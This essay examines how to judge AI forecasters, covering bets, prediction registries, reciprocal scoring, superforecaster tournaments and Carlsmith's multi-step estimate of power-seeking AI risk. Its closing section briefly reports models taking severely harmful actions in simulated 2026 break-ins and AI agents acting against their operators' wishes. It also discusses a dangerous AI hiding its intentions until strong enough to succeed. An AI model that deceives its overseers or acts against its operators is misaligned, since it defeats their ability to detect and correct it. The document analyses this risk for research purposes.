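Someone who risks $20,000 to win $2,000 breaks even with a 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000). Anyone who takes that bet for profit must therefore believe the chance is higher, and the other side should believe it is lower.

| Event | Stake on "yes" | Stake on "no" | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027 | $20,000 | $2,000 | 91% |
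| AI draws three of the five pictures by June 2025 | $100 | $100 | 50% |
| AI gets an A on five of Caplan's six exams by January 2029 | $500 | $500 | 50% |
| US output per person grows by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033 | $60,000 | $240,000 | 20% |
| The AI market crashes | $5,000 | $25,000 | 17% |

The fourth bet comes from *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), in which the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet against the economist Benjamin Moll and one other. The fifth, from *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, shows how little the odds can reveal about what each side believes. Remmelt also stated that he gave a crash about a 25% chance, and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) gave it about 4%. Any break-even probability between those figures would have suited both of them.

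The odds reveal a good deal about Brundage's confidence but almost nothing about Gary Marcus's. If the ten tasks were independent and equally hard, Brundage would need about an 89% chance on each, including writing prize-winning books, to reach 91% overall. Marcus would profit on average if he had even a 10% chance of winning, and both men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. They have also promised to donate the same amounts whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

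A bet shows where someone stands relative to their opponent, not which camp they belong to. For example, in 2022 Barnett and Besiroglu bet against fast AI progress, but each later bet on AI progress against someone more skeptical. A bet that is declined or ignored produces no result. Gary Marcus says he twice offered Elon Musk a million-dollar bet on Musk's predictions and never got a reply.

Bets on catastrophe itself have a more basic problem, because nobody could collect after human extinction. The usual solution is for the skeptic to pay first. Suppose a skeptic gives $100 today to a worried person, who agrees to repay $200 in ten years if humanity survives. To anyone certain of survival, this is a loan at 7.2% interest a year. To someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction, the expected repayment is $180, which is equivalent to about 6.1%. A large disagreement about extinction therefore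 changes the interest rate by only about one percentage point, and people accept different rates for many ordinary reasons. Whether someone takes the bet may depend at least as much on their need for cash as on their expectation of extinction.

### A fairer registry

A fair registry would take equal numbers of questions from each camp, or draw them at random from a source that neither camp controls. Everyone would give a probability for every question, including those on topics their own camp might not choose, such as reported deaths for enthusiasts and benchmark scores for skeptics. Outside graders would decide how each question resolved without knowing who wrote it or what anyone had predicted.

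The registry would also count the questions that people skipped and publish forecasts on questions that graders threw out. Otherwise forecasters could improve their record by avoiding difficult questions. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters, scores each missing forecast as 50%, the same as if the forecaster had answered that both outcomes were equally likely.

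| | Questions from both camps or at random | Probabilities from everyone | Outside graders, blind to the author | Unanswered questions counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest's 2025 survey | No, AI Digest chose them | Partly, since many people gave a median without a range | No, though most answers were published figures | One dropped risk category appears without a result |
| State of AI Report | No, its authors write them | No | No, its authors grade them | It lists nine open predictions |
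| Marcus–Brundage bet | No, the tasks come from Marcus's essays | No, only odds | Outside panel, not blind | The panel can rule on untried tasks |

AI Digest's survey comes closest to a fair test. Its forecasts were far off on revenue but not on most benchmarks. AI Digest could meet most of the listed conditions by letting each camp write half the questions and hiring someone else to grade them.

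The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, is unusually open about its record. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025. That is 48% correct, or 57% with half credit for partials. The latest year had two hits, five partials and three misses, so its score ranges from 20% if partials count as misses to 70% if they count as hits. The report itself advises readers to be suspicious of partials.

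None of these figures shows whether the forecasters tend to expect too much or too little. A 48% hit rate would be excellent if the State of AI Report had given each prediction a 48% chance and poor if it had said 80%, but it gave no probabilities. Its predictions also mostly say that something will happen, so a typical miss is an event that came late or never came. In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become part of the US–China trade war within a year, but that took until about 2022. A list like this can show that forecasters expected too much, but hardly ever that they expected too little, because it omits the events they failed to foresee. Marcus's lists of things that won't happen have the opposite flaw. The State of AI Report's clearest underestimate came from one of its few negative predictions, that investment in humanoid robots would trail off.

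### AI as question writer, grader and forecaster

AI could greatly reduce the work of running a fair registry. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads news articles and company forecasts, proposes questions and has other AI agents reject the weak ones. It drafted 14,073 questions from about 2,500 texts and kept 1,499. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of those were flawed enough to throw out, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. Once the outcomes were known, AI agents answered the questions with about 95% accuracy. A person would need about 325 hours to check all the answers, at 13 minutes each.

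The system replaces the human author, who might have a point to prove, but someone still chooses what it reads. It would produce something like the skeptic's list above from reports of AI failures, and something like the enthusiast's from announcements of new models. Its graders also discarded too few questions. An expert checked a sample of 100 and found three that should have been discarded, of which the system had caught one. Missing such questions would be a serious fault in a test of the two camps, because they tend to argue most about borderline events.

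One AI grader can also be consistently more generous than another. Cotra used two models, Fable and Sol, to grade her own predictions. Fable's answer was that an AI had probably organized a child's birthday party without anyone documenting it, and Sol's was that this probably hadn't happened. Fable also graded a video milestone as met at first, but when Cotra asked for examples, the models found only simpler scenes. Two cases aren't enough to show that Fable is too generous, but a registry that relied on a single model could pick up that model's bias.

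An AI forecaster could also provide a baseline. If it gave the skeptic's questions an average probability of 20% and the enthusiast's 70%, readers would know how much the two lists differed before any camp answered. This requires the AI to forecast well. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute claimed that AI had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment disputed the claim and also objected to the questions, which included whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup.

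Half of ForecastBench's questions come with a forecast from a prediction market or forecasting site, which the AI can copy. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market. No entry, including the superforecasters, did demonstrably better after correcting for the number of entries tested. When the institute's own baseline models weren't given the market's forecast, they did little better than answering 50% every time.

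Metaculus runs a different comparison, in which people and AI systems forecast the same new questions. AI has nearly caught up with professional forecasters on short-term questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a gap that chance could easily explain. A year earlier, the gap was 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI.

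Even an accurate AI forecaster might be a poor baseline for questions about AI. Crowds have repeatedly underestimated AI benchmark results, and a system that stays close to the crowd would make the same mistake. Forecasters who shared the crowd's bias would then appear unbiased.

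## Does near-term accuracy say anything about the risk of catastrophe?

A good near-term record is some reason to trust a person's view of how fast AI will improve. It is a much weaker reason to trust their view of the risk of catastrophe, because the camps disagree mostly about what would happen once very capable AI existed, and few resolved forecasts address that.

### Accuracy and estimates of risk

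The 2022 tournament provides the most direct test. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions correlated with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-term accuracy provides "limited evidence" so far about whose long-term estimates are most credible.

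A correlation near zero doesn't rule out a real relationship. Even with all 169 participants, chance alone can easily produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. A score on 38 questions also depends partly on luck, which pulls the observed correlation toward zero. If only a fifth of the variation in scores came from lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as about 0.13 (0.3 × √0.2), too small to distinguish from chance.

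Two opposite effects could also have canceled out. People who expect disasters of every kind lose a little accuracy on each one that doesn't happen. The same people may have expected fast AI progress in 2022, which would have made them more accurate on the benchmarks. According to the institute's announcement of the tournament results, participants who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates of biological and nuclear risk.

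The simplest explanation is that the worried and unworried participants made similar short-run forecasts, so their scores could not differ much. Karger and colleagues found that the people most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They suggest that people look for evidence that supports their views, and do so more freely when they won't be embarrassed by a bad score. But the same pattern would appear if the worried participants were reasoning well, because someone who thinks only AI far beyond today's is dangerous has no reason to make unusual forecasts about next year.

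A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement offered some evidence on the other side. Scott Alexander had singled out a few forecasters with especially strong records in his yearly contests, including the Metaculus crowd and a group called Samotsvety, and they gave higher probabilities of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster did. The reader conceded that this was a small sample picked out by one blogger.

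### Predicting what other people will say

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, so the tournament's organizers instead measured how closely participants predicted each other's forecasts, which is called intersubjective accuracy. Participants who did well on this measure gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

The method is called reciprocal scoring. Organizers divide forecasters with good records into two separate teams, and each person earns more the closer their answer is to the other team's median. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains why this might work. If you expect the other team to research the question carefully, your best way to match its answer is to research it carefully too.

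Rewarding forecasters for matching one another can go wrong, as an example in the paper shows. Anna, Bob and Charlie must each predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could say zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Any of these answers can win, and nobody gains by changing once the other two have settled on one. The method produces the careful answer only if at least one of them is certain to do the work, the others know this, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number.

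Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions with known outcomes. People randomly assigned to it were about as accurate as people scored against the outcomes, and both groups beat a third group with no incentive to be accurate. In another study, superforecasters used the method to estimate how many lives each of 13 American policies against COVID-19 would save. Those estimates couldn't be scored against outcomes, because nobody can observe the same country without the policy. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using similar measures to judge how informative a question is and how much a safety measure would help.

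Hadshar compares the median AI forecasts of all participants with those of the fifth who were best at predicting others:

| Event caused by AI by 2100 | All superforecasters | Best-predicting superforecasters | All AI experts | Best-predicting AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Human extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

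The method itself could have produced much of the skeptics' apparent advantage in these numbers. If people tend to assume that others think as they do, anyone whose own view is close to the median will predict the median well. The participants most worried about AI did overestimate how worried everyone else was. Superforecasters' advantage also came from predicting other superforecasters, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. The AI experts who predicted best were a group of only five.

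Reciprocal scoring also can't detect a bias that the whole group shares. If the organizers had used it for the question about Olympiad gold, they would have given the best score to someone who correctly predicted the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3%, even though AI later won gold. Karger and colleagues answer that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect their peers to be biased, which is a fair defense on subjects where those records exist.

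Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, doubt that the method's assumptions hold for extinction. If there is little evidence to find, more work won't bring people closer to the truth. The tournament's medians are also public now, so forecasts in a future tournament could converge without anyone having learned anything, because participants could start from those medians and adjust them slightly.

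The tournament's results give another reason for caution. There is some evidence that people who predict others well are also more accurate on short-range questions. If that were true of this group, and if accuracy went with lower risk estimates, the most accurate people on the 38 resolved questions should have been less worried than the rest, but they weren't.

### Why a failed forecast can still matter

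A person's near-term and long-term forecasts may come from the same view of AI. LeCun, for example, doubts that AI will take over, partly because he expects slow progress outside a few fields. If a view repeatedly leads to bad one-year forecasts, fifty-year forecasts based on it deserve less trust.

Suppose someone is 90% confident that AI will remain a collection of narrow tools, in which case they put the chance of catastrophe at 0.05%. They give a 10% chance to the view that AI will soon surpass people at most things, in which case they put it at 5%. Their overall estimate is

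0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 5% ≈ 0.55%

Suppose the next year's results are ten times as likely under the fast view as under the narrow one. The forecaster's odds on the fast view rise from 1:9 to 10:9, or about 53%, and their estimate of catastrophe rises to about 2.7%, nearly five times what it was. Someone who dismisses every surprising result as a special case never makes this adjustment, which is an error even if no catastrophe ever happens. But no amount of progress can raise the forecaster's estimate above 5%, because that is the probability they assign to catastrophe if AI does surpass people.

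The argument also assumes that a person's estimate of the danger comes from their view of AI. But people who give higher estimates for AI also tend to give higher ones for biology and nuclear weapons. This suggests that part of the estimate comes from something more general that a new AI benchmark record has no bearing on, such as how fragile they think civilization is.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at forecasting elections carries over to forecasting extinction. But AI milestones are much more similar to AI catastrophe than elections are, and they accept that skill at forecasting some AI milestones is evidence of skill at forecasting others. They also say that if anyone must use estimates of extinction risk, superforecasters' estimates deserve more weight than AI experts', because trained generalists have tended to forecast better than specialists. Later results from the tournament's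 resolved questions don't support that reason. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the superforecasters were less accurate than the experts on AI.

### Very capable AI, and what happens after it

To see how much AI progress should change a skeptic's mind, it helps to split the estimate in two:

chance of catastrophe = chance of very capable AI × chance of catastrophe if it exists

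This leaves out disasters caused by weaker AI, but it covers what the camps mostly argue about. Benchmarks, time horizons and mathematical proofs are evidence mainly about the first factor.

A skeptic might give a 20% chance to very capable AI this century and a 0.6% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, for an overall estimate of 0.12%. If AI then improves so fast that the skeptic becomes certain very capable AI is coming, the estimate rises to 0.6%. The gap between the skeptic and a concerned person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% shrinks from 19.88 percentage points to 19.4, or by about 2%.

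As a ratio, the change is larger. The concerned person's estimate was 167 times the skeptic's and is now 33 times the skeptic's. The skeptic's estimate rose fivefold, which should matter to anyone deciding how much to spend on precautions. But the example assumes that the concerned person was already sure that very capable AI was coming. If their 20% instead came from an 80% chance of such AI and a 25% chance of catastrophe given that it exists, the same proof would raise their estimate to 25%, and the gap would widen to 24.4 points.

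Real estimates follow a similar pattern. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that could cheaply replace all human labor) would arrive by 2070. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction through AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median therefore went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. When the organizers extended the question to 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, so a good part of the disagreement was about how long a catastrophe would take.

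An exercise with more steps shows more precisely where the disagreement lies. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, and the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to estimate each one. Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, paid for the work. Carlsmith, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, reports the results. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

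| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and understands how to gain power | 65% | 80% |
| They have good reasons to use it | 80% | 90% |
| AI that doesn't seek power is much harder to build than AI that only seems safe | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
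| That outcome counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps, giving them a combined probability of 42% compared with his 21%. They were far more optimistic about the last three, giving them a combined probability of 0.5% compared with his 25%. If the first two steps became certain, the superforecasters' overall probability would rise only from 0.21% to 0.29%.

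Multiplying the probabilities of the steps may understate how likely people think catastrophe is. The superforecasters' direct estimate for the whole chain was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland warns that dividing the risk into steps may bias estimates downward. Like many of the concerned participants in the 2023 study, he would rather start from what has to go right. Carlsmith points out that the last step is more a question of ethics than of forecasting. Without it, the totals are 5.4% and 0.5%, still a tenfold difference.

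Carlsmith lowered his own estimate slightly after seeing the superforecasters' numbers. He found few of their written arguments persuasive, and he was unsure how far to defer to them on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. But he accepted that he should adjust somewhat, because numbers higher than his would have made him more confident, so lower ones had to make him less confident. When new forecasts or benchmark results come out, both camps could likewise ask themselves whether the opposite result would have changed their estimates.

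### What a quiet year is worth

The likelihood ratios used to compare the experts with the superforecasters on the tournament's AI results also show why ordinary events do little to settle the argument about catastrophe. If both camps gave a new model a 70% chance of passing a test and it passes, the ratio is 1, so the result favors neither camp.

Another year without a catastrophe is nearly as uninformative, because both camps expect it. Someone who gives catastrophe a 20% chance by 2100, spread evenly over the 74 years after 2026, gives it about 0.3% a year. A skeptic who gives it 0.12% over the same period gives it less than 0.002% a year. One year without a catastrophe favors the skeptic's estimate by about 1.003 to 1, and reaching 20 to 1 would take about a thousand such years. These years are stronger evidence against someone who concentrates the danger in a short period.

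Small probabilities are hard to check even when the same kind of event can happen many times. Suppose one forecaster gives each of many independent events a 0.1% chance and another gives each a 1% chance. Every time the event fails to happen, the first forecaster gains by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009 to 1. The number of cases needed to reach odds of 20 to 1 is

ln(20) / ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 331

| Probabilities to tell apart | Cases without an event needed for odds of 20 to 1 |
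|---|---|
| 0.12% and 20% | 14 |
| 0.1% and 1% | 331 |
| 0.01% and 0.1% | 3,327 |

A single event after 331 quiet cases would cut the lead of the forecaster who said 0.1% from 20:1 to 2:1, because the event favors the forecaster who said 1% by 10:1. AI catastrophe is especially hard to judge because we can observe only one civilization developing advanced AI. The camps' estimates in the top row are far enough apart that 14 independent cases would separate them, but each case would have to be a separate civilization.

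It is also unclear how well people can put numbers on such small risks. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the risk of extinction as odds ("1 in X") instead of a percentage, their answers were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, since experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But an effect a thousand times smaller would still change an estimate by a factor of a thousand. Part of the difference between the camps' estimates could therefore come from how people turn "very unlikely" into a number.

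### Forecasts that took 25 years to resolve

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within six months. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence about forecasts of ten years or more and found little he could learn from. Many old forecasts were too vague to grade, such as one from 1964 that expected automation to have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Others lacked probabilities. For some, nobody had recorded what a simple rule would have predicted, so a high score might only mean that the questions were easy. In many cases, nobody had planned to check the answers.

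A better test became possible in 2022, when some forecasts that Philip Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997 came due. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. Specialists and well-educated generalists had estimated the chance that certain countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that certain borders would change.

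On nuclear weapons, the specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and the others 0.057. On borders, the specialists did no better, at 0.097 compared with 0.092. Accuracy declined over longer horizons on both subjects, but about 2.5 times as fast on borders. So forecasting skill can last for decades on some subjects, but expertise doesn't guarantee that it will.

The study also tested an accusation like the one skeptics make against AI researchers, that specialists exaggerate the danger that makes their field important. Specialists and non-specialists both expected too many new nuclear powers, but specialists overestimated by less. When forecasters gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a nuclear power, specialists were wrong 23% of the time and non-specialists 45%. Both groups expected too little change in borders.

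Tetlock and colleagues warn against relying heavily on these results. The study had only four nuclear specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and just three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers had also chosen subjects that change slowly, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance of success.

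The closest parallel to AI catastrophe is a question from 1997 about the use of a nuclear weapon in combat:

| Nuclear weapon used in combat within | Nuclear specialists, average | Others, average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons more accurately than everyone else, but both groups gave almost the same estimates of the risk of nuclear war over 50 and 100 years. The specialists' better record therefore doesn't narrow the uncertainty about nuclear war this century. They also scored better on the first 25 years, but this is weak evidence of skill. Their average estimate was 11%, compared with 18% for the others. Because no country used a nuclear weapon, the outcome favors the lower estimate, but by less than 1.1 to 1.

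Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had begun before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the others on the question instead of better, because they had given it a lower probability. They recommend logarithmic scoring for disasters because it penalizes such misses heavily. But no scoring rule can make up for having only one history. As they point out, nobody can tell whether the true risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the world had about a 28% chance of getting through those 25 years without a nuclear war, so the absence of one favors the tiny risk by only 3.6 to 1.

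The 2022 tournament should eventually provide similar evidence for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare accuracy on questions that resolved by 2024 with accuracy on questions for 2030 and 2050. If the forecasters who were accurate on the 2024 questions are also accurate on the 2030 questions, there will be more reason to consult the best of them about 2050.

### Forecasts that depend on an "if"

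Another way to learn from long-range forecasts is to ask for them under different assumptions, such as the chance of catastrophe if governments require safety testing and the chance if they don't. The difference between the two forecasts may not be the effect of testing.

Karger and colleagues use mask mandates to illustrate the problem. A forecaster might believe that masks save lives and still predict more COVID-19 deaths in a year with a mandate than in one without, because governments are most likely to impose mandates when many people are dying. Similarly, a strict AI testing law is more likely to pass if AI has already done something frightening, so a forecaster could give a higher chance of catastrophe "if the law passes" while thinking that the law would help.

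Karger and colleagues suggest asking people to suppose that the government adopts the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged for the moment. This gets closer to measuring the effect of the policy itself. But the government usually won't adopt it, and then the forecast never resolves. So they combine such questions with reciprocal scoring, which again leaves the forecasts vulnerable to shared mistakes.

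Assumptions about dates are more useful for comparing the camps. If everyone estimated the chance of catastrophe assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2030, the answers would show how much of their disagreement is about timing. A skeptic who had answered 0.5% also could not attribute a much higher estimate in 2030 to AGI arriving sooner than expected, because the question already assumed that it would arrive by then. They would have to say what else had changed their mind.

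### Near-term evidence about the danger itself

Some evidence available now bears on what very capable AI would do, most obviously whether advanced models behave as their developers intend. When Anthropic simulated one of its 2026 break-ins, two newer models took severely harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 did. If such rates keep falling as models become more capable, controlling AI will look easier than the concerned camp expects, but if they rise again, it will look harder.

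Evidence about control may do less to bring the camps together than one might expect. The superforecasters in Good Judgment's exercise already thought that safe AI would probably be much harder to build than AI that only seems safe, so becoming certain of this would raise their combined estimate of the risk of catastrophe by a factor of only 1.7. The estimate would rise fourfold if they became certain that power-seeking systems would do a trillion dollars of damage, and twentyfold if they became certain that such damage would grow until humanity lost power. Their estimate is low mainly because they believe people will stop a failure before it spreads.

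That belief has consequences that people can measure every year: how long AI agents act against their operators' wishes before anyone notices, whether the operators can stop them at once, and whether the damage from the worst incident is growing. OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to stop or notice some of the 2026 break-ins, which is mildly worrying on the first measure. But the break-ins happened during tests, and none caused anywhere near a trillion dollars of damage.

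Scientists estimate the risk from large asteroids partly by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, as Narayanan and Kapoor describe in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Researchers could try something similar with a record of AI incidents sorted by size. The extrapolation would be much less reliable, because large and small asteroids obey the same physics, while an AI capable of taking power might behave differently from one that can only break into a company's computers. A skeptic could point out that even a billion-dollar incident is far less severe than human extinction. Someone in the concerned camp could reply that the most dangerous system would behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, so a record without incidents would be weak evidence of safety.

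Both replies are reasonable, but anyone who dismisses one result as evidence must also dismiss the opposite result. Suppose a test has only two results, good behavior and bad. Anyone who thinks good behavior is equally likely whether AI is dangerous or safe must think the same of bad behavior, since the two probabilities add up to one. So a concerned person who says a model's good behavior is no evidence either way can't treat bad behavior as a warning, and a skeptic who says the break-ins are no evidence about takeover can't be reassured by a year in which no agent escapes.

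One result can still be stronger evidence than the other. If a dangerous kind of AI would misbehave in a given test 30% of the time and a safe kind 5% of the time, misbehavior is 6 to 1 evidence for the dangerous kind, while good behavior is only about 1.4 to 1 evidence for the safe kind. It would take six good results from independent tests to outweigh one bad result. Neither camp has published figures like these for the tests that AI companies already run.
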